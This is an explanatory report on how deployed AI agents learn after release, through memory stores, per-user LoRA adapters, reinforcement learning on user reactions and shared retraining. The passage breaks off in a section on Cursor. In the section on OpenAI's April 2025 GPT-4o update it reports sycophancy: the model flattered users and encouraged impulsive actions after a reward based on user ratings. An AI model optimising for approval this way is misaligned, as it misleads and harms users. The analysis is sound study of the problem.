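# What deployed AI agents may learn: adapting to one user and changing the model everyone shares

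## What can a deployed agent learn, and where is it kept?

An AI agent is a language model with the software, tools and stored files that let it act over many steps, for example by reading a codebase, editing files and running commands. A company trains the model before release, but the agent's behaviour can keep changing once people use it. It can adapt to one person by drawing on stored records of what that person said and did. Users' actions can also lead to changes in the model that serves everyone. Continual learning means any lasting change in a system during deployment, whether in its stored files, its surrounding software or the model itself.

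A mistaken note about one user misleads that user's agent, and someone can delete it, but a mistake trained into the model can affect everyone who uses it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows how to remove such a mistake reliably. Much of the argument over what agents may learn is based on this difference.

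A developer asks a coding agent to test a change. The agent runs `pytest`, a common command for Python projects, and most of the tests fail. The developer replies that this project uses `make check`, which starts a test database first. The agent tries again and the tests pass. Where the agent's software stores the correction determines whether it still has any effect tomorrow, on a colleague's machine or in another project.

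### The parts that can change

A model's responses depend on its weights, an enormous set of numbers. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that each connection in a neural network has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit's activity influences the next. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network produces useful outputs. When one set of weights serves all of a product's users, that set is the shared model.

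Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a narrower set of examples. It can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the new training overwrites abilities the model already had. A popular way to avoid this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. Transformer compares the additional weights to a sticky note in a cookbook, because they can adjust what the model already does but can't teach it an unrelated subject.

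The context window is the text that a model can take in at once, including the provider's instructions, the conversation so far, the files the agent has opened, and the output of its commands. Windows have grown very large. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an earlier Google flagship, could hold roughly two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels. A session is the interaction that takes place in one context window, so a new session starts with a new window.

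A memory store is text or data outside the weights, such as a folder of notes or a database, that an agent can write to and read back in later sessions. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that writing to such a store takes few resources and people can read what is in it, but the agent has to retrieve an entry every time it uses one. Retrieval copies the entry into the context window, which makes the store and the window easy to confuse. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes them by where the information physically persists, so a note from a database is still external memory while it is in the prompt.

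### Four levels of learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), sort AI systems by the part through which they adapt.

- A **frozen** system carries nothing from one query to the next. It would run `pytest` again at the very next request unless the developer repeated the correction.
- **In-context** learning builds up over the turns of a session and ends with it. The agent uses `make check` all afternoon and has lost it by the morning.
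- **Storage-based** learning writes to an external store that outlasts the session. The weights stay the same, and the agent reads the correction back the next day.
- **Parameter-based** learning changes the system's own parameters after release, in response to experience. Usually that means the weights, though the category also covers changes to how the agent's components fit together.

One system can combine several of these. A coding agent that keeps notes, for example, learns both in context and through storage. The scheme leaves out a customer's one-off fine-tuning job and a provider's release of a new version because, although both change weights, neither happens continuously and automatically as the system gathers experience. If the developer's conversation ends up in the training data for next year's model, the correction may well affect some of that model's weights, but this does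 not make today's agent a parameter-based learner.

The same work describes all four levels with the same notation. A system has an internal state, *z*, which includes its past inputs and outputs, its memories and its weights. When an input *x* arrives, the system draws its output from a probability distribution, p(· | *z*, *x*), that depends on both state and input. After each turn, an update rule produces a new state from the latest input, the system's output and any feedback from the environment. In a frozen system, *z* keeps its starting value, so the distribution varies only with *x*.

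Suppose the developer types "run the tests" on Monday and again on Tuesday. The input *x* is the same both days, but if the agent saved a note in between, *z* has changed. `make check` is now more probable, though not certain, because the output is still sampled from a distribution. A colleague using the same product and weights without the note has a different *z* and will probably see `pytest`. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that testers should track how such systems change after release, since a check at release covers only their initial state.

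Not everyone would call all of this learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative piece uses "continual learning" only for changes to weights and excludes memory features, which it regards as looking things up. Transformer likewise holds that a model with a database of notes cannot really learn from its mistakes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, by contrast, argues that learning can happen in a memory store if the store improves what the agent does later and isn't just a record the agent can recite. The disagreement is partly about the word "learning", since on any definition an agent that ran `pytest` on Monday and runs `make check` on Tuesday has changed its behaviour while its weights have stayed the same.

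### Place, scope and content

Discussions of an agent's "memory" tend to mix several questions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* criticizes classifications in the research literature for confusing where an experience is stored with the form it takes and the rules for managing it. The paper separates those three, but it does not separately classify changes by whom they affect, a distinction that is hard to do without when deciding what an agent may learn. The useful questions are therefore where a change is stored, whom it affects and what it alters.

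A deployed agent keeps what it learns mainly in the context window, the memory store and the weights. It can also use activation memory, a less familiar place where software saves the intermediate results of the model's calculations instead of text. These results are fast to reuse, but they work only with the model that produced them, and people can hardly read them or edit a single fact in them.

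Scope is the set of people whose agents a change can affect, whether one user, a team or everyone. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that both storage-based and parameter-based learning can run separately for each user or centrally for all of them. The best-known products keep separate memories for each user and share the same weights across all users.

| Where the change sits | It reaches one user | It reaches several users or everyone |
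|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Notes on one developer's machine | Facts about a codebase that every contributor's agent reads |
| Weights | A small LoRA set that the software loads for one person only | The shared model |

Copilot Memory, a feature of GitHub's coding assistant, belongs in both cells of the top row. It stores user-level preferences, which apply only to the person they came from, and repository-level facts, which are available to everyone who uses the feature on that codebase. In the bottom row, Google's Vertex AI platform already lets customers train LoRA weights for its Gemini models. These customers are more often companies than individuals, but the same technique could produce a set of weights for a single user.

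What an agent learns also varies in content. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish capabilities (what a system can potentially do) from propensities (what it tends to do, such as when it refuses, how honest it is and what style it adopts). They compare both to psychological traits in people, because both show up across many situations. Factual knowledge, such as a customer's billing record or a stored access key, affects behaviour in particular cases and is of little use for predicting what the system does elsewhere. They also treat affordances, the tools and permissions that a deployment provides, as a separate category.

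The correction can lead to any of these. "This project runs its tests with `make check`" is information that is useful only in that project. "Always run the tests before reporting that the work is finished" changes a propensity. If the agent became better at working out how any unfamiliar project runs its tests, it would gain a general capability, because the improvement would carry over to other tasks and users. If the developer also let the agent start the database by itself, that would add an affordance.

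A line of plain text in a memory store can record a fact or change what an agent tends to do, as the instruction to run the tests every time does, so knowing where something is stored is not enough to tell what kind of thing was learned. Results do not always show which kind of change took place either. An agent with the note will do better on this project than one without it, but a success rate measured only on this project would look much the same if the agent had instead become more capable.

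### Where the correction goes

At first the correction exists only in the session. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that every session begins with a fresh context window, so the next session starts without the correction. The correction can also disappear before the session ends. When a conversation grows long, the software may compact it, replacing the full text with a shorter version. An instruction the developer gave only in chat may drop out, and the agent then goes back to `pytest`.

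The next place is the user's memory store. In Claude Code, a feature called auto memory, on by default in local sessions, lets the agent write notes for itself. One of its four kinds of note covers corrections and approaches the user has confirmed. The agent judges what will be useful later and skips whatever it can work out from the code, so it may not record a passing remark. Explicitly asking it to remember something is more reliable. Each project has its own folder of plain text files with an index. At the start of each conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first. The files are not shared between machines, so a note about `make check` applies only to that user, in that project, on that computer.

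In Copilot, the same correction could reach colleagues at once. GitHub lists build commands among its examples of repository-level facts, which are available to every contributor who has the feature. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* suggests asking the agent to find out how changes are verified in a repository and to remember the command for that repository. Only a user with write access to the repository can give rise to a fact. The software stores each fact with pointers to the code that supports it, and the agent checks those pointers against the current code before relying on the fact. Entries that go unused for 28 days expire. Still, a developer who thinks of the remark as a private note could be surprised to find it shared. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company changed the permission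 prompt to show whether an entry will be visible to one person or to all contributors.

A team can also write the command into a shared instruction file. Claude Code reads one named CLAUDE.md, which teams normally keep under version control with the rest of the project. Anthropic recommends it for build and test commands, and says one sign that an instruction belongs there is that the user is typing the same correction as in the last session. Moving the command from one person's notes into this file is an example of promotion, the step that makes something learned from one user available to others. For notes on a developer's own machine, Microsoft recommends verifying the information against the code, moving it to the project's documents, putting the change through the team's normal review, and then updating or removing the private copy so that the two don't diverge. Claude Code treats CLAUDE.md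 as context, so the agent may not always follow it. A team that needs the tests to run before every commit has to use a hook, a command that the software executes whatever the model does.

The last place a correction can be kept is the data for a future training run. If its terms and the user's settings permit, a provider may collect the conversation and train a later model on it along with many others. It is hard to predict what that model will retain. One exchange about one project's `make check` will probably leave no retrievable fact. Thousands of similar exchanges might teach the model to look for a project's own test command before trying the common one, which is a propensity, or make it better at finding that command. Any effect of the single correction would be a slight change in behaviour for everybody. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes the general trade-off,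 in which an experience absorbed into weights may help in cases beyond the one that produced it, but its effects become difficult to localise, date or delete.

### Whether weights still stay fixed during use

Developers usually hold a model's weights fixed while people use it and change them only between versions. A January 2026 piece from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A company may gather feedback, fine-tune a new version, test it and release it, but conversations do not alter the model people are talking to. Transformer gives a practical reason for this. If all user feedback went straight into the weights, hostile users could easily make the model racist, and enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

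As far as public evidence shows, the practice still held for the large general-purpose models in late 2026. The firmest statement is Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, which, as of November 2026, commits the company to keeping the weights and configuration of an existing model ID unchanged and releasing any update under a new ID. The commitment does not cover the short aliases that some older models have. These point to the most recent snapshot, so a customer using one could receive new weights without changing anything.

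For other providers the evidence is less direct. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, from October, treats fixed weights as normal for today's agents. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, write that existing models cannot effectively transfer what they pick up in context into their long-term parameters. Both papers propose remedies and so may overstate the gap, but there would be little reason to write them if the leading products had already closed it. Behrouz and colleagues propose a scheduled offline phase in which a model moves recent material into its weights. Google publicised the method on 27 October 2026, and Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* still described it as a design that might ship. Exceptions exist at a smaller scale. For example, Inc. Russia reports that the start-up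 Trajectory has a platform that retrains customers' open models on data from their own work applications.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not, including for a user with no memory store. Anthropic cautions that the software around a model, including the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the logic that samples each output, can change while the model ID stays the same, and that this occasionally produces small differences in what users see. Several things besides a new model could make a developer's agent go back to `pytest` one morning. The note may have moved past the 200-line limit, a colleague may have edited the shared file, or the provider may have updated its servers.

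## How does an agent adapt to one user?

The developer's saved note about `make check` is an example of user-level personalisation, a lasting change in an agent's behaviour that comes from one user's interactions and affects only that user. Most products personalise this way, by storing text about the user outside the model. Researchers have also trained a small set of extra weights for each person, and in 2026 one group trained agents continuously on their own users' reactions.

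### The memory cycle

A note helps only if the software keeps it and gives it to the model when it is relevant. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a system from Meta with a deliberately simple memory. In the paper's example, a user named Kate asks for her favourite drink. The agent has no notes about her, so it asks what she likes, and she says Coke.

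The software first checks whether Kate's answer is worth recording. In PAHF, a language model filters each piece of feedback, discarding remarks such as "Thank you" and passing on real preferences. If the model discards a real preference by mistake, the error is hard to notice later because the store has no record of it.

If the remark passes, a language model condenses it into a short note in plain English. The software saves the note with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things have similar embeddings. The software stores each user's notes separately.

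The new note may conflict with an old one, so the software looks for the most similar note it already has about Kate. If the similarity is above a threshold, a language model writes an updated note that replaces the old text. Otherwise the new note becomes a separate entry. This works well if Kate says she now prefers Sprite. It is less reliable if she says she prefers tea when she's sleepy, which is an exception to her liking for Coke and shouldn't replace it. The similarity score measures only how alike two notes are, so the language model has to work out whether they conflict. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that resolving conflicts and removing duplicates can overwrite earlier records.

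When Kate next asks for a drink, the software turns her request and a description of the scene into an embedding and fetches the few notes closest to it. A stored note therefore has no effect if others always rank above it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

The retrieved text then has to get into the context window. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, the model requests a file from its memory folder and the application returns the contents. PAHF adds a step in which a language model reduces the retrieved notes to the points that matter for the current task before the agent chooses its action. The agent may still ignore the notes, or use them and do no better, so a tester has to check each stage separately to find out why a memory failed.

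### Asking first and correcting afterwards

In PAHF, the agent asks the user a question before acting if the request is ambiguous and its notes don't resolve the ambiguity. After acting, it accepts a correction if it got something wrong. The agent can learn from either the answer or the correction by adding or revising a note.

Asking a question helps when the agent can tell that it lacks information, but an agent that is confident about a preference that has since changed sees no reason to ask. In the example, Kate corrects the agent on the second day, so on the third it brings her tea when she is sleepy. By then she has switched to coffee, and the agent can learn this only from another correction.

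Liang and colleagues prove a bound on how many mistakes such an agent makes. Suppose a user sets *T* tasks and changes preferences at most *K* times, and a fraction *γ* of the tasks are ambiguous. On each ambiguous task, the agent can ask *k* questions, each with *m* possible answers. If it also updates its memory after the first error following each change, its expected number of mistakes is on the order of *K* + *γT*/*m*ᵏ. The first term counts one mistake for each change of preference. The second term counts mistakes on the ambiguous tasks, where each well-chosen question divides the chance of error by at least *m*.

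If a user changes preference three times over 1,000 tasks, 200 of them ambiguous, and the agent asks one four-way question per ambiguous task, the formula gives 3 + 200/4, or 53 mistakes. A second question on each ambiguous task reduces this to about 16. An agent that never uses corrections does much worse. If the user switches once between two options at a random moment, any such agent will, on average, make mistakes on at least about a quarter of tasks, or 250 in 1,000.

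The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and that a correction always reveals the right action. Real users are less reliable, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF does not explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

### How well PAHF worked

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on simulated users in two settings. In one, a robot in a home or office fetched or put away objects for 40 users. In the other, a shopping agent chose one of three products, or none, for 20 users. Language models with detailed personas played the users, but fixed rules judged each purchase in the shopping test. Many of the household personas had unusual preferences, so that the agent could not succeed by common sense alone.

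Each test had four phases. In the first, the agent started with an empty memory and learned the users' preferences from feedback. The second tested it on new tasks for the same users, without feedback. The third repeated the original tasks with changed preferences, and the agent could learn again. The fourth tested it on new tasks under the changed preferences. Each phase had 1,200 household tasks or 900 shopping tasks. The main experiments used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for every version of the agent, so the versions differed only in their memory and feedback. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version got right in the two test phases.

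| Version of the agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

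Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised the final scores by 0.5 to 3.4 points, and the smallest of these gains is within the margin of error. Questions were more useful during the learning phases, when they prevented many early mistakes that the final scores don't reflect.

After preferences changed in the household test, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than an agent with no memory. It had written confident notes in the first phase, so it rarely asked again. The same agent did well on shopping after the change, so an outdated memory is not always worse than none.

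The scores before and after the personas' preferences changed are not directly comparable, probably because the new preferences were easier to guess. The agent without memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8% on household tasks, although it had no way to learn. One of the personas, Alex, originally wanted herbal tea when drowsy and later wanted an energy drink, which is closer to what most people would expect.

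The results may not apply to real people, who may give vague corrections or none. The best shopping agent also still failed on more than half of the tasks under the original preferences.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store

Commercial assistants also write and retrieve text about their users, but the companies publish less about how they choose what to keep. Their help pages give more detail about what a user can see and delete.

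OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026, lists the sources ChatGPT may draw on, including past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. The newer version of memory continually updates a broad summary of the user's circumstances, while the older one keeps a list of separate items. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from a user's chat history. By OpenAI's own measurements, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

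ChatGPT users can read and correct the summary, but it may leave out details that the system can still use. The list of sources under a reply may also be incomplete. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the chat or file it came from. To remove a saved fact, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any copies in the summary, files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. A separate setting controls whether the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models.

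Claude's memory is easier to inspect. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes it as a list of short files, arranged by topic, which users can read, edit or delete one at a time. Claude adds to them during a conversation, and each project has a separate memory. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, though users can allow this. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that Claude never stores some information, including government ID numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks.

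Deleting a chat with Claude doesn't delete the memories that came from it. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats, so a fact that a user deletes from memory could come back from an old conversation. On company accounts, owners cannot view or edit an individual's memories, but data exports for administrators include them. If an owner turns memory off for the whole organisation, this permanently deletes everyone's memories.

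Gemini combines what it learns in conversation with information Google already holds. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how users can save, edit and delete instructions such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes." Gemini can also draw on past chats, and this setting was on by default when *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced it. An optional feature, Personal Intelligence, connects Gemini to services such as Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube. In March 2026, Google offered it only to adult subscribers in the United States. Google continues to change these controls, and its privacy page of 26 October 2026 also lists a "Memory summary" setting.

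To stop Gemini from using information from a connected app, the user has to disconnect the app and delete every chat that contains the information. If they do only one of these, Gemini may still find it in the app or an old chat. Changes to an email or photo can take days to affect Gemini's answers. Turning Personal Intelligence off in one chat doesn't stop Google from saving that chat and using it to personalise another, but using a temporary chat avoids this.

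### Putting a user's preferences into weights

A memory store supplies text that the model reads each time. Training can instead build a preference into the weights, so the model follows it without a reminder. The usual method is LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter.

A language model contains many large grids of weights, called matrices. One such matrix, *W*, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. With LoRA, the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The product *BA* is the same size as *W*, so the software can add the two together. Training changes only *B* and *A*, which together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in *W*.

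The 8 is the adapter's rank. Every row of *BA* is a mixture of the same eight rows in *A*, which limits how varied the change can be. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but needs more storage. In a model with 128 matrices of this size, a rank-8 adapter would take about 17 megabytes at two bytes per number. Adapters for a million users would take about 17 terabytes.

Researchers trained separate parameters for each user before LoRA became the usual choice. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes UserAdapter, a 2021 method that trained a short set of numbers for each user and put it in front of the model's input. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), Zhaoxuan Tan and colleagues proposed giving every user a LoRA adapter, a method they called One PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) Per User, or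 OPPU. OPPU trains the adapter on a user's history and loads it when that user returns.

OPPU isolates users less completely than its name suggests. According to *PLUME* (2026), it first trains one adapter on the combined histories of all users, then a personal adapter for each user. Deleting a user's personal adapter would therefore leave their influence on the shared one.

Personal adapters can also overfit to a user's past. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports that OPPU adapters fit a user's old writing style so closely that the model stops responding to instructions to write differently. The paper left OPPU out of its tests with style instructions for this reason, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. If it is common, a user whose tastes change would have much the same problem as Kate, but with no note to correct.

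Later methods mainly try to use fewer resources. PER-PCS assembles an adapter for a new user from pieces of other users' adapters, without further training. FDLoRA trains both a personal and a general adapter and sends only the general one to a central server. *PLUME* finds that OPPU's performance falls sharply at lower ranks, so shrinking each adapter doesn't work well. Its method instead makes smaller adjustments for each user within a structure that all users share.

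### Training an agent on its user's reactions

An adapter of this kind learns from a collection of past writing. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead keep training an agent while people use it. They use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a good score. The agent, OpenClaw, is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer, while its model runs on a server that receives the conversations.

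After each action, a second model reads what happened next and scores the action +1, −1 or 0. For example, a user having to ask again suggests that the first answer was poor, while a passing software test means the action probably worked.

Some replies also explain what the agent should have done. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first," the judge turns this into a short hint. The software adds the hint to the original prompt and recalculates how likely the model would have been to choose each word of its answer. Training then moves the model's ordinary probabilities towards these new ones, so that it may check the file next time without the hint. Wang and colleagues use both scores and hints because most turns produce a score, while hints are rarer but contain more information. They also limit how much a hint can change each probability, since large changes made training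 unstable.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated users who worked with school maths problems. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-generated, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users never stated these preferences in their first message. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to be satisfactory three times in a row.

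This took 15.0 sessions on average when each user had a separately trained model, and 15.1 with each of two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee. The trained model was faster for the teaching assistant (11.8 sessions against 14.8 for the better memory system) but slower for the student (19.2 against 13.4). Training was therefore not clearly faster when each model learned from only one person. However, a trained model doesn't have to read retrieved notes every time, which Wang and colleagues regard as a long-term benefit.

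When all three users trained one model together, the average fell to 10.3 sessions, while the memory systems' results hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three preferences are related for the model, so progress on one helps with the others. The test also made sharing easier than it might be in practice, because the users had different jobs and the model could tell from the task which style to use. Two students who wanted opposite styles for the same homework would be a harder test.

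The experiment used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and still needed eight graphics processors: four for training, two for running the agent and two for the judge. It measured preferences by simple signs, such as a reply's length or whether it included a phrase like "well done!" Subtler preferences could take longer to learn.

### How the methods compare

| | Memory store | One adapter per user | Agent trained on one user's reactions |
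|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap to write, but retrieved text takes up context | A training run and a stored file for each user | Continuing training, a judge and a separate model for each user |
| Can the user read it? | Yes, if the product shows the entries | No | No, though the hints may be readable if the software keeps them |
| Deletion | One entry at a time, plus any copies | Easy to delete entirely, but removing one fact means retraining | Restore an earlier version or retrain |
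| Isolation from other users | Depends on keeping the stores separate | The personal adapter is separate, but its starting point may contain others' data | Separate only if nobody else trains the same model |

A memory store has clear advantages for facts and preferences that people can put into words. Kate can read "prefers tea when sleepy" and change it, but she couldn't find the same preference among the 65,536 numbers in an adapter, let alone the millions in a full set. Weights make more sense for things that are hard to describe, such as someone's writing style, and for habits that a user would rather not have the model look up every time. However, Wang and colleagues warn that a personally trained model may contain private information and that malicious feedback could corrupt it.

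Keeping each user's personal weights fully separate is difficult because of the resources it takes. PER-PCS and *PLUME* save storage by sharing components between users, and OPPU starts with an adapter trained on everyone's data. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the agent learned fastest when three people trained one model together, so a correction from the student could also change how the agent answered the teacher.

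## How do users' interactions change the model that everyone shares?

The three simulated users in Wang and colleagues' experiment trained one small model directly. In a large commercial product, a conversation goes through more steps before it can change the model's weights. The provider needs permission to use the conversation, then collects it, filters it and turns it into a signal that a training program can use. It then trains, tests and releases a new version of the model. The developer's remark about `make check` could be lost at any of these stages.

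### Permission, collection and filtering

Assistants usually have separate settings for memory and training. OpenAI, for example, lists memory controls and model-improvement settings as separate options. If a ChatGPT user leaves memory on and turns training off, the assistant can remember their project's test command next week, but new conversations do not become training data. If the user instead turns memory off and leaves training on, the assistant forgets the command, but OpenAI may use the conversation to train a model for everyone.

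ChatGPT's training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", was on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts as of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Turning it off keeps new conversations out of training, but not earlier ones. Notebookcheck, a technology site, points out that memories, connected apps and uploaded files keep working when the setting is off, and that a single action in the interface can still send a whole chat to training.

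OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models), unless the customer agrees. Its Atlas browser has an additional setting that allows training on the pages a user visits. This setting is off by default and available only to people who have the main training setting on.

Anthropic gave its existing consumer users until 8 October 2025 to accept new terms and decide whether to allow training on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). If they allow training, Anthropic may keep their new and resumed chats, with identifying details removed, for up to five years. If they don't, Anthropic removes any conversation they delete from its back-end storage within 30 days.

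| Account or content | Training setting at the start | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | On | Turn it off for new conversations |
| ChatGPT business and education workspaces, OpenAI API | Off | Depends on the organisation |
| Pages visited in ChatGPT Atlas | Off | Turn it on if the main setting is also on |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max (existing users in 2025) | The user had to choose | Change it at any time |

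Users who have allowed training on their chats can later turn it off. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that this stops the company from using their stored chats in new training runs, but does not remove the data from models it has already trained or from training runs that have already started.

Providers disclose little about how they filter the data they collect. TokenFeed, a site that summarises AI news, reports that OpenAI runs a tool called Privacy Filter on public datasets and on conversations from users who allow training. It also describes the training setting as off by default, which contradicts OpenAI's help page, so the report is weak evidence about the details.

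### From reactions to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after an update went wrong, gives the clearest public description of the remaining stages. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a very large body of text. It fine-tunes this model on good example answers written by people or other models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, rating the responses the model writes to each prompt.

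The rating combines several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts, and small changes to these weights can have large effects.

In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.5, while users' ratings give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.71 to 0.62. At 40% it still scores higher, 0.68 to 0.66, but at 50% it scores lower, 0.65 to 0.70. If a team starting at 30% tested two changes separately, each adding ten percentage points to the weight of the ratings, the honest reply would score higher in both tests, but making both changes together would train the model to flatter.

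Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of abilities such as maths and coding, and separate safety tests that can block a launch. Experienced staff also talk to the model to see how it behaves, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares it with the old one on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage.

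### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. The company also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI offered only an early assessment of their combined effect, so the incident does not prove that the ratings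 alone were responsible.

The A/B test was a weak check on this because it measured whether users liked the new model, partly through the same kind of ratings that had helped train it. Users did like it. The automated tests also looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results and released the model anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

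By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, because this was quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B test results look good.

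OpenAI also saw cases in which a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. A model that already tends to agree could give more validation to a user whose stored memories record a grievance. The change in the weights affected every user, but how it affected each one depended partly on what the software had stored about them.

### How a "Nerdy" personality spread goblins

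After the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit so many people. ChatGPT let users pick a preset personality, including "Nerdy", a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Each person chose a style for their own conversations, but OpenAI had to train the shared model to perform it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors and seemed harmless. The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

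The system prompt for Nerdy called for playful language but not for goblins, so OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, goblins also became more common without it, by nearly the same relative proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. A feedback loop could then strengthen the habit. The model wrote answers containing goblins, some became examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learned from them. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and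 pigeons.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to avoid mentioning them.

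The reward that caused the goblins came from OpenAI's own attempt to teach a style, not from users' ratings, so the case is not evidence about the effects of user feedback. It does show that a feature meant to affect one user at a time can change the model for everyone if building it involves training the shared weights. The comparison with and without the prompt is unusually direct evidence, although OpenAI ran it on its own models and nobody outside the company can repeat it.

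### Cursor's five-hour cycle

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor, which makes a coding editor and agent, has retrained its models on users' behaviour much more often.

It began with Tab, a model that suggests a developer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a simplified version of the reward. A suggestion that the developer accepts earns 0.75, one that the developer rejects earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

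0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The average reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%. It is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so training teaches the model to stay silent in the second case without anyone having to write a rule for when to interrupt.

To improve the weights *θ*, Cursor uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

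∇*J*(*θ*) = E[∇ log π(*a* | *s*, *θ*) · *R*(*s*, *a*)].

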